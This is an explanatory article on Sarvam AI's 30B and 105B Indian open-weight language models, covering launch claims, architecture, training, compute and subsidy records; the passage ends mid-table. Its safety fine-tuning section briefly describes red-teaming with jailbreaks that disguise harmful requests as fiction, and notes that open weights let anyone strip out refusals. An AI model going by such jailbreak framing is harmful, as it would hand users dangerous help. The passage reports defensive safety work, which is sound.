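# Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B: India's open-weight language models and the evidence on how good they are

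## What Sarvam announced, and the ideas needed to judge it

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI announced both on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and released them for download in early March. It trained them in India, using computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, with particular emphasis on Indian languages. Sarvam says the models are competitive with foreign models of similar size and better than them in Indian languages.

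### Making and measuring a language model

The figures in the names count parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. Sarvam 30B has about 30 billion. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30B* (2026), the model's entry on the Indian government's repository AI Kosh, gives the file size as 59.92 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. A larger model can usually do more, but it needs more memory and computation. Both Sarvam models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the parameters (the active parameters) to process a given piece of text, so a model's size can mean either its total or its active parameter count.

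A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It takes in the tokens so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once.

Training begins with random parameters. During pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training a model "from scratch" means doing this stage from random values instead of starting with parameters that another company has already trained. In post-training, the developer gives the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then has it attempt problems and rewards the attempts that pass a check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs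 (reinforcement learning). Post-training usually costs far less than pre-training, and many companies do only post-training, using somebody else's model.

Both Sarvam models are reasoning models, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. This tends to help a great deal in mathematics and programming, but it also makes each answer slower and more expensive because the model has to generate the extra tokens.

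Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and the score is the percentage of right answers. The score depends partly on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and scoring code used to run the test. Most scores published with a new model are company scores, which the developer measured itself. They may be accurate, but the developer chose the benchmarks, the settings and the rival models. An outside test is run by someone else, who normally uses the same harness for many models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, published one such test, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, in April 2026. Outside testers can also make mistakes, such as running an unfamiliar model with unsuitable settings, but they have less reason than the developer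 to favour it.

### Sarvam's earlier models

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in August 2023. Both came from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that works on Indian-language technology.

The company's first widely noticed language model, Sarvam-1, appeared in October 2024. It had 2 billion parameters and covered English and ten Indian languages. Sarvam pre-trained it from scratch in five days on 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, the training text included about two trillion tokens in Indian languages, a similar amount of English, and a lot of computer code. On MMLU translated into the ten Indian languages, Sarvam-1 averaged 44.4%, ahead of the 38.3% scored by Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with four times as many parameters. On the English original, Llama led by 61.2% to 47.6%. Sarvam reported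 these scores itself, and they are modest, since guessing gives about 25%. They do show that training focused on Indian languages can help a small model beat a larger one in those languages, even while it trails in English.

Sarvam-M, from May 2025, was more capable, but Sarvam had not pre-trained it. The M stands for Mistral, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, because Sarvam started from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model from the French company Mistral. Sarvam then post-trained it for Indian languages, mathematics and programming. By Sarvam's measurements, Sarvam-M scored an average of 20% higher than its base model on Indian-language benchmarks and about a point lower on MMLU in English. Sarvam also used a foreign model, Google's Gemma 3, as the base for its model that translates among India's official languages, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation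 model with Gemma 3*.

Before it announced its 2026 models, Sarvam had pre-trained a language model with one-fifteenth as many parameters as Sarvam 30B. The government had meanwhile chosen the company as one of 12 organisations to develop Indian foundation models, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026).

### The launch and the release

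Kumar presented the models on stage on 18 February, and IANS's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals* summarises the announcement. Kumar said that Sarvam 30B activates only 1 billion parameters for each token it produces, which keeps it cheap to run, and that it does well on reasoning benchmarks among models of its size. Sarvam trained it on 16 trillion tokens and gave it a context window of 32,000 tokens. Sarvam 105B activates 9 billion parameters and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The company intends it for harder reasoning and for agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools such as web search.

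Kumar said the larger model outperforms DeepSeek R1 on several benchmarks. R1 is the Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025. South First's *Sarvam AI unveils LLMs trained for Indian languages* (2026) reports that he also said Sarvam 105B is only about one-sixth of R1's size. He said it is cheaper than Google's Gemini Flash and better on many benchmarks, and stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Indian languages.

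The audience also saw demonstrations. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, describes a chatbot named Vikram, after the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, that conversed in Hindi, Punjabi and other languages, and an interaction that ran on a basic phone with a physical keypad. Such demonstrations show that the system works in the cases presented, but they don't provide an error rate or a comparison with a rival. The audience also couldn't check the benchmark results by running the models themselves, because Sarvam had only promised to release them at that point.

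Sarvam released the models about two weeks later. It put the weights (the trained parameters) on AI Kosh and on Hugging Face, the most widely used public site for sharing models. The AI Kosh entry for Sarvam 30B is dated 4 March, and the entry for the larger model, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), is dated 6 March. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives 6 March as the date of the official rollout. The AI Kosh entries list 2.4 billion active parameters for the smaller model, not counting those that only convert tokens into numbers, and 10.3 billion for the larger. On stage, Kumar had said 1 billion and 9 billion.

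The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. Sarvam calls the models open-source, but "open-weight", the term CIOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India* uses, is more exact because people can download and run the models but Sarvam has not released the training text. The weights are more useful than the training text for judging Sarvam's claims, because outsiders can run the same model that the company measured. The missing training text matters mostly for questions about where the models' abilities came from.

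### The claim to be competitive

At the launch, according to Outlook Business, Sarvam compared the 30B with Google's Gemma 27B, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, OLMo from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron-30B, Alibaba's Qwen-30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison covered solving mathematics problems and writing correct code.

In March, Sarvam published a fuller comparison in its release text, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. It added one model to the list for the 30B, GLM 4.7 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. It compared the 105B with GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. A separate table compared the 105B with models that Sarvam described as substantially larger and of the previous generation, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

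Sarvam generally describes the models as "globally competitive for their class". It made a stronger claim for the 105B, writing that it "matches or outperforms most open and closed-source frontier models of its class". It wrote only that the 105B "remains competitive" against the larger models, a weaker claim than Kumar made on stage.

The comparison depends on what "class" means. Sarvam 30B and Gemma 27B are peers by total parameters, which determine how much memory a model needs. But Gemma uses all of its 27 billion parameters on every token, while Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion and so does far less computation. A draw between the two would therefore be a better result for Sarvam than it looks. However, Gemma and the Mistral model are not reasoning models, and Sarvam notes under its table that it includes them for completeness. A reasoning model should beat them at mathematics, so a win there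 is weak evidence. Qwen-30B and GPT-OSS-20B are more demanding comparisons because, like Sarvam 30B, they reason before they answer and activate only a few billion parameters.

The age of the rival models also matters. The full name of the Qwen model in the table ends in 2507, for July 2025, and the Mistral model's ends in 2506, for June 2025. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a chronology of open-weight releases, dates Alibaba's next generation, Qwen 3.5, to 15 February 2026, three days before Sarvam's announcement (*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Sarvam's March tables contain no Qwen 3.5 model. A model can be competitive with the rivals in such a table and still trail others that developers could download in the month of its release.

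### The claim to lead in Indian languages

In the release text, Sarvam claims that both models have the best results yet on Indian-language benchmarks, ahead even of models "significantly larger in size". Its claim is narrower in the AI Kosh entry for the 30B and on the Hugging Face page for a compressed version of the 105B, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, which both describe the best performance across 22 Indian languages "for its model size". To support the narrower claim, Sarvam 30B has to beat models of similar size, such as Gemma 27B and Qwen-30B. A much bigger model could still do better, but that would disprove only the broader claim.

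Indian languages are hard for models built outside India. The constitution lists 22 scheduled languages, which use 12 scripts. Good text is scarce. Sarvam AI found in 2024 that Indian-language web pages often lacked depth and quality, so it used synthetic text to fill the gap. Foreign tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often need four to eight tokens for a word in an Indian script, compared with 1.4 for an English word. When chatting, many people type Indian languages in Latin letters (romanized text) and mix in English. An example in Sarvam's account of Sarvam-M includes "ekta function likhun", Bengali for "write a function". Romanized spelling varies from writer to writer, and a model that knows Bengali mostly from formal text may handle it badly. Sarvam wanted its new models to handle such writing, and India Science and Technology's *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual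 Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit* lists Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, as part of their training text.

Sarvam reports that Mistral Small, the base of Sarvam-M, solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM-8K benchmark in English, 82% in Indian languages, and 44% in romanized Indian languages. The mathematics is no harder in Latin letters, so most of the drop must come from reading the question or writing the answer. Post-training raised the romanized score to 82% in Sarvam-M. This suggests that a developer who works on the problem can remove much of it, and that the resulting model could well beat a general-purpose foreign model on romanized text even when the foreign model is stronger overall.

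That makes the second claim plausible even without the 2026 results, but it is hard to test. Sarvam AI complained in 2024 of a shortage of standard benchmarks for Indian languages, and it wrote its own for the new models. An average over 22 languages can also hide poor results in some of them, and Sarvam devoted much of its multilingual training text to the ten most widely spoken.

### The claim to have built from scratch in India

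Sarvam AI states in its release text that it trained both models from scratch and entirely in India, and carried out every stage in-house. Kumar made a broader claim at the launch: "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency." Padmanabhan, who quotes him, takes this to mean that Sarvam relied on no external datasets.

The broader claim cannot cover Sarvam-M or the translation model, which were built on models from Mistral and Google, so Kumar presumably meant only the new models. The claim is doubtful even for those, because the release text lists open datasets as a source of the fine-tuning prompts, although Sarvam says it produced all the answers internally. NVIDIA, whose chips and software libraries Sarvam used, also lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam deployed. Neither fact contradicts the narrower claim, because a developer can start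 from random parameters and train in an Indian data centre while using an American company's chips and other people's data.

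## How the two models are built and trained

Sarvam trained both models from scratch, but their design is largely standard. They are transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and Sarvam built them from components that other developers had already published. NVIDIA, whose engineers helped build the models, likens the larger one's attention mechanism to that of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that DeepSeek turned into R1. An established design is a sensible choice for a company's first models of this size, because a failed training run is expensive. It also means that any quality advantage over Gemma or Qwen probably has to come from the data and the training.

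### One token's path through a layer

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in both Sarvam models, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the list in two steps. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to calculate a probability for every token it could write next.

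In a conventional (dense) model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. Sarvam kept this arrangement only in the first layer. Each later layer has 128 smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to Sarvam AI's Hugging Face pages, the number is six for Sarvam 30B and eight for Sarvam 105B.

Consider a token that reaches one of these layers in Sarvam 30B. For each expert, the router has 4,096 learned numbers. It multiplies them one by one with the token's 4,096 numbers and adds up the products to get a single number, z. The sigmoid function then converts z into a score s between 0 and 1:

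s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Six experts with high scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Each expert's weight is its score divided by the sum of the six scores, then multiplied by 2.5. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, they add up to 4, so the first expert's output gets a weight of 0.56 and the last one's gets 0.31. The layer also adds the output of one further expert, the shared expert, which processes every token. NVIDIA explains that the shared expert handles features common to all text, which leaves the others free to specialise. The layer's settings are in a configuration file that accompanies a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face.

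The remaining 122 experts do nothing for this token. The next layer has its own router and its own experts. Choosing six experts out of 128 allows 5.4 billion combinations in each layer. The experts specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as Hindi or algebra, and often in ways that match no category a person would recognise.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Mixture-of-experts training can go wrong through routing collapse. Early on, a few experts receive more tokens than the rest by chance. The extra training makes them improve faster, so the router learns to send them still more tokens. Eventually most experts are nearly untrained, and the large model performs like a small one. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because developers usually spread the experts over many GPUs and the rest have to wait for the busiest one.

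Many earlier mixture-of-experts models computed the router's scores with softmax, which divides e^z for each expert by the sum of e^z over all experts. Softmax scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. Softmax also turns small differences in z into large differences in score. If z is 6 for one expert and 3 for another, softmax gives the first a score about 20 times as high, while sigmoid gives them nearly equal scores of 0.998 and 0.953. With sigmoid, an expert that gets ahead early therefore has less of an advantage in the weighting.

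Sigmoid alone can't prevent collapse, though. For the same values of z, both functions rank the experts in the same order, so the router would pick the same six. The expert-bias term changes the choice by adding a number to each expert's score before the router picks the highest scores. In the usual version of this method, the training program counts how many tokens each expert has received, then slightly raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. An expert with a score of 0.48 and a bias of 0.05 is then chosen over one with a score of 0.50 and no bias. The bias affects only the selection, so the layer uses the original score of 0.48 when it combines the experts' outputs.

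The older remedy for uneven routing was to penalize it by adding an auxiliary loss to the training objective. This spreads tokens more evenly across experts, but it can also push the router away from the experts that would best predict the next token. Sarvam says its own balancing uses no such loss.

Sarvam AI reports in its release text that sigmoid scores improved the balance and reduced collapse, and that the bias steadied the routing, but gives no measurements. The claim is credible because DeepSeek-V3 also combines sigmoid scores with a bias, as does a 295-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

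### Total and active parameters

The two models share this layout but differ in size and in their type of attention.

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 32 billion | about 106 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Layers | 19 (18 with experts) | 32 (31 with experts) |
| Experts in each such layer | 128 and 1 shared | 128 and 1 shared |
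| Experts chosen per token | 6 | 8 |
| Inner width of an expert | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Attention | grouped query | multi-head latent |
| Pre-training tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |

The configuration file gives enough detail to check the smaller model's parameter count. Each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 × 1,024 numbers, or 12.6 million parameters. With 129 experts in each of 18 layers, that makes 29.2 billion. Attention, the routers and the first layer's dense network add about 0.8 billion. The two tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back add 2.1 billion, because the vocabulary has 262,144 entries. The total is 32.2 billion, which agrees with the 32 billion that Artificial Analysis reports. It also agrees with the 59.92-gigabyte file on AI Kosh, if the site counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes and each parameter takes two bytes.

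Each token uses only seven experts per layer. Across all layers, these experts have 1.6 billion parameters, and the other parts of the layers add 0.8 billion, for a total of 2.4 billion active parameters, which matches Sarvam's published figure. The same calculation for Sarvam 105B gives 106 billion total parameters and 10.3 billion active ones, assuming it has the same vocabulary and number of attention heads (64) as the smaller model.

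At the launch, Kumar had given 1 billion active parameters for Sarvam 30B and 9 billion for Sarvam 105B. The second number was not a slip on stage, because ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) quotes a Sarvam post from the next day that repeats it. A different way of counting does not easily explain the gap. Counting only the chosen experts, without attention and the shared expert, gives 1.4 billion for Sarvam 30B, which someone might round to 1 billion, but it gives 6.2 billion for Sarvam 105B, far below 9 billion. NVIDIA's *Sarvam*, a page of software documentation, lists 3 billion for the smaller model, which could include the 1.1 billion parameters of the output table.

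The published configuration supports figures of 2.4 billion active parameters per token for Sarvam 30B and 10.3 billion for Sarvam 105B, which are better to use than the launch figures. The correction makes little difference for Sarvam 105B, but Sarvam 30B does more than twice as much computation per token as its launch figure implied.

### Attention and the KV cache

Attention needs memory as well as computation. For every token, each layer computes queries, keys and values, which are shorter lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how relevant each one is, then averages their values, weighted by relevance. It does this in parallel in units called heads, each of which can pick up different relationships. Sarvam 30B has 64 of them.

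The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token and each conversation needs its own, so on a busy server it can limit how many people one GPU serves at once.

Sarvam 30B keeps the cache small with grouped query attention. Its 64 heads each have their own queries, but groups of 16 share one set of keys and values, so the model stores only four sets. The memory per token is

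2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. With 19 layers, 4 key-value heads of size 64 and two bytes per number, this gives 2 × 19 × 4 × 64 × 2 = 19,456 bytes, or 19 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). If all 64 heads stored their own keys and values, the cache would need 304 KiB per token, 16 times as much.

Raschka also gives a cache size of 19 KiB for Sarvam 30B, and 96 KiB for a research model with the same 48-layer structure as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the design behind the Qwen model in Sarvam's comparison. Sarvam's cache is about a fifth as large, mainly because the model has far fewer layers. It therefore also processes each token in fewer successive steps, which might reduce quality, though only tests of the finished model can show whether it does.

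Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, instead of separate keys and values for each head, and reconstructs what each head needs from that list. According to Sarvam, the list has 576 numbers. DeepSeek-V3's list is the same length, and documentation from the software company Modular shows that its last 64 numbers encode the token's position, which leaves 512 for the compressed content. Sarvam's list is presumably divided the same way.

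Because a single list serves for both keys and values, the factor of 2 for storing them separately drops out. The cache takes 32 × 576 × 2 bytes = 36,864 bytes per token, or 36 KiB. Without compression, each of the 64 heads would need a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128, and the cache would take 32 × 64 × (192 + 128) × 2 bytes per token, or 1,280 KiB. The compressed version is about 36 times smaller. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the uncompressed cache would take 160 GiB, more than one of the H100 GPUs used in training can hold. The compressed cache takes 4.5 GiB.

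Sarvam 105B's latent attention stores 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, slightly more than the 1,024 bytes Sarvam 30B stores with grouped query attention, although Sarvam describes latent attention as reducing memory further. Latent attention does save memory compared with grouped query attention that uses four groups and keys and values as large as those of Sarvam 105B, which would need 2,560 bytes per layer. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also cites DeepSeek's experiments, in which latent attention gave better quality than ordinary attention and grouped query attention gave worse. However, latent attention requires an extra multiplication to reconstruct the keys and values.

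### How much text the models can take in

Sarvam announced a context window of 32,000 tokens for the 30B in February, Artificial Analysis listed 65,000 in April, and the configuration file gives 131,072. These numbers probably refer to different things. The configuration file sets the highest position the software will accept, which doesn't guarantee that the model works well at that length. The 65,000 figure matches the 65,536-token limit Sarvam used in its benchmarks. It is unclear why the launch figure was lower, but Sarvam may have been quoting the limit of its service at the time or of an earlier stage of training.

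The difference matters for a reasoning model even when the question is short, because the model's intermediate steps also take up space in the window. Sarvam let the model write up to 65,536 tokens in its mathematics tests. Running Sarvam 30B with a window of 32,000 tokens could cut off its longest attempts and lower its score.

The launch announcement, Sarvam's model page and Artificial Analysis all give a context length of 128,000 tokens for the 105B. Both models mark a token's position by rotating parts of its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position, but Sarvam adapted this method to long texts differently in each. In Sarvam 30B, it made some of the rotations very slow, so that distant positions remain distinguishable. In Sarvam 105B, it used YaRN, which rescales the rotations so that a model trained on shorter texts can handle longer ones.

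### Pre-training

Sarvam pre-trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion. This is a reasonable way to divide limited computing resources, because the 105B needs about four times as much computation per token. Long training is also worthwhile for a small model because it still takes little computation to run afterwards.

The training text included web pages, computer code, mathematics, specialised reference material and multilingual text. Sarvam tested different mixtures in trial runs and chose one that favoured reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. It also generated synthetic text for every category, as it had for Indian languages in 2024. But a model trained on synthetic text picks up the errors and tendencies of the model that generated it.

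Sarvam favoured the ten most widely spoken Indian languages in the multilingual text, so the models probably saw less of the other 12 scheduled languages. A model can use some facts it learned in English when it answers in Maithili, but fluent grammar and natural phrasing depend more on text in the language itself.

Pre-training had three phases. The first and presumably longest was general training on the broad mixture. Sarvam calls the second "mid-training", a term developers generally use for a shorter phase on more carefully chosen text, often with more mathematics and code. The third phase extended the context window, which usually means training on long documents. Developers tend to leave this until last because attention takes much more compute on long sequences. Sarvam does not say how many tokens it used in each phase.

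Sarvam reports that the 105B overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early in training", and suggests that its methods scale efficiently. This is weak evidence, because after the same number of tokens the larger model has used more than four times as much computation and would be expected to be ahead. A lead at equal computation would be stronger evidence, but Sarvam doesn't say which comparison it made.

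### Supervised fine-tuning

A pre-trained model continues text, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead.

Sarvam found most of the prompts in public datasets easy, repetitive and of low quality. A model learns little from tasks it can already do, so the company used its own models to label the prompts by subject, looked for subjects with too few prompts or only easy ones, and generated new prompts to fill the gaps. It also filtered the example responses for quality.

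The training set also included records of agent tasks, some from simulated environments and others from real software repositories. Each record shows a task step by step, with each request to a tool, the tool's output, and the next action. The model learns from these records how to call a search engine or run a program, and how to use the result. Ordinary web text contains few examples of this, so it would be hard to learn from pre-training alone.

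### Safety fine-tuning

Sarvam trained the models to handle harmful requests in the same way, with prompts and model answers. It first classified the risks and wrote an internal specification of how the model should behave, which it says it based on the "constitutions" that leading AI companies have published to set out their models' intended values and limits. The prompts covered risks that any developer would consider and others specific to India. Sarvam gives no examples of the Indian risks, but caste, relations between religious communities and local forms of fraud are obvious candidates. A model that has seen only American examples of abuse could easily miss an insult that depends on caste.

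Sarvam also used automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. Some of these prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a novel. Sarvam paired each prompt that succeeded with a safe response and added the pair to the training data.

This is a conventional method, and the description alone isn't enough to judge how well it worked. Sarvam's release text has no figures for how often the models refuse harmful requests or wrongly refuse harmless ones. It also has no information on whether the safety data covered all 22 languages and romanized text, which matters because safety training in one language does not always carry over to another. Since the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can train the refusals away.

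### Reinforcement learning

The tasks in this final stage covered mathematics, programming, science, web search and tool use. Some rewards came from automatic checks and others from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for qualities like following instructions, formatting and structure. Sarvam also adjusted the rewards to favour structured reasoning and concise answers. Its description of this stage does not mention Indian languages, so the models probably gained most of their ability in those languages in earlier stages.

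Sarvam based the system on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and the program compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

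| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about correctness from the task, although generating eight long answers may have taken a lot of computation. It could still learn something if the answers received different rubric scores for style.

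Sarvam dealt with this waste in two ways. Before training, it tested the tasks on open models and early versions of its own, and removed those that the models always or never solved. During training, it used adaptive sampling, which tracks how often the model currently solves each task, estimates how much the model could learn from further attempts, and divides a fixed budget of answers among the tasks accordingly. Sarvam compares this to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit.

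Extra answers help most on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has only a 34% chance of containing at least one correct answer. With 32 answers, the chance is 81%. If the model solves a task half the time, a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers in 99% of cases, so extra answers would add little. As the model improves, hard tasks become easier and the budget shifts to other tasks.

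Answers also differ greatly in length, so many GPUs would stand idle if the system waited for the slowest answer before each update. Sarvam therefore ran generation, scoring and updates independently. This meant some answers came from a slightly older version of the model, but Sarvam limited how old they could be. NVIDIA says Sarvam used its NeMo-RL software library in post-training, while Sarvam describes its reinforcement-learning infrastructure as its own. Both may be right if Sarvam built its system on top of the library.

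To correct for the age of an answer, the program compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that generated the answer. If the probability has risen from 1% to 1.5%, the ratio is 1.5. Standard GRPO limits this ratio, for example to 1.2. Once a token in a good answer exceeds the limit, it has no further effect on the update. The limit keeps training stable, but it tends to exclude rare tokens from the update, because their ratios change quickly. Some of these tokens are useful, such as a word like "wait", which can mark the point where the model starts to correct an error.

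Sarvam instead used its own objective, which it says was inspired by CISPO, a method the Chinese company MiniMax published in 2025. CISPO also caps the ratio, but uses the capped value only as a weight, so the token in the example still contributes to the update with a weight of 1.2. Sarvam reports that training was more stable than with the standard method, but it gives neither its formula nor a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

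Many developers also add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning. Sarvam left it out, arguing that it conflicts with the aim of increasing the reward. Without the penalty, the model can change more as training raises the reward, and the developer doesn't have to run a second copy of the model for comparison. But the model may also lose good behaviour that the rewards don't measure. Sarvam lists no safety tasks for this stage, so the loss could include the refusals it had just trained the model to make. Sarvam reports "no evidence of reward collapse", but the reward could remain stable even if the model lost such behaviour.

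### How much computation the training took

A common estimate of the computation for pre-training is 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per active parameter.

For Sarvam 30B, the rule gives 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10^23 operations. For Sarvam 105B, it gives 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10^23. So training the larger model took about three times as much computation, even though it used less text.

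The estimate is somewhat low even for pre-training. It leaves out the attention step that compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. It also leaves out the output table, because Sarvam doesn't count it among the active parameters. The vocabulary is so large that including the table would raise the estimate for Sarvam 30B by almost half, to 3.3 × 10^23, and the estimate for Sarvam 105B by about a tenth.

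The rule also leaves out any computation outside the final pre-training run. Sarvam used more for trial runs, synthetic text, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it hasn't published enough figures to estimate how much.

NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam spread its training over more than 4,096 H100 GPUs. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a third of that speed, 4,096 of them would take about two days to perform the operations in the basic estimate for Sarvam 30B and just over six days for Sarvam 105B. Actual runs take longer because hardware fails and GPUs spend time exchanging data, and mixture-of-experts models often run at less than a third of peak speed. Sarvam acknowledges that other laboratories trained their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets.

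## What public records show about "built in India"

Sarvam rented the H100 GPUs for its two models from Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, and the government paid part of the bill. Outsiders can use the records of that support to check part of Sarvam's claim that it built the models in India, although several of the most useful figures come from press reports, not official documents.

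### The government's support

The money came from the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, according to Lokmat Times' *In less than 24 months, India AI Mission has set up a* (2026). That is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. The original plan, in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, included at least 10,000 GPUs and a centre to develop Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. The Mission had passed 34,000 GPUs by May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Private companies supply the GPUs and rent them out at subsidised prices.

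According to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*, the Mission chose Sarvam on 26 April 2025 to develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion, so it is a little smaller than planned.

In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, put Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at Rs 246.72 crore (about $27 million), or 2.4% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, secured four times as much, according to The Tribune's *India's sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission*.

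PIB's figure probably overstates what the government paid. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam received 4,096 H100 GPUs from Yotta, with a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore (about $11 million) towards a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore. PIB's figure is almost identical to the project cost, so PIB seems to have counted the whole cost as support. The subsidy covers 40% of the cost, which would leave Sarvam to pay the other Rs 148 crore.

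Other accounts of the terms conflict with this. In a document of 4 February 2026, PIB put the support for model developers at up to 25% of their computing costs. Outlook Business reports a 100% subsidy for companies that train foundation models, which doesn't fit its own figures for Sarvam. Kumar described a 40% discount in November 2026, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). That figure is the best supported because it matches the rupee amounts for Sarvam's allocation. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports Kumar's point that the subsidy went to the GPU providers and not to Sarvam, but Sarvam still benefited through a lower price.

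The government was to get a stake in Sarvam in return for its subsidy. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cites the Economic Times, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. The newspaper expected them to become 1–2% of the company during a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy, but the government would receive the money only once it could sell the shares.

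### Was the allocation large enough?

Fine-tuning a foreign model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so the size of the allocation is a useful check on Sarvam's claim that it trained its own.

The basic estimates of pre-training computation are 2.3 × 10^23 operations for Sarvam 30B and 7.4 × 10^23 for Sarvam 105B. At a third of its peak speed (a utilisation of 33%), an H100 performs 1.2 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the two models together need

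(2.3 × 10^23 + 7.4 × 10^23) / (1.2 × 10^18) ≈ 810,000 GPU-hours

Sarvam had the 4,096 GPUs for six months, according to the website veda.ng, which cites press reports. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the allocation comes to 17.9 million GPU-hours, 22 times the estimate. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed utilisation:

| Utilisation | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B | Both | Share of 17.9 million |
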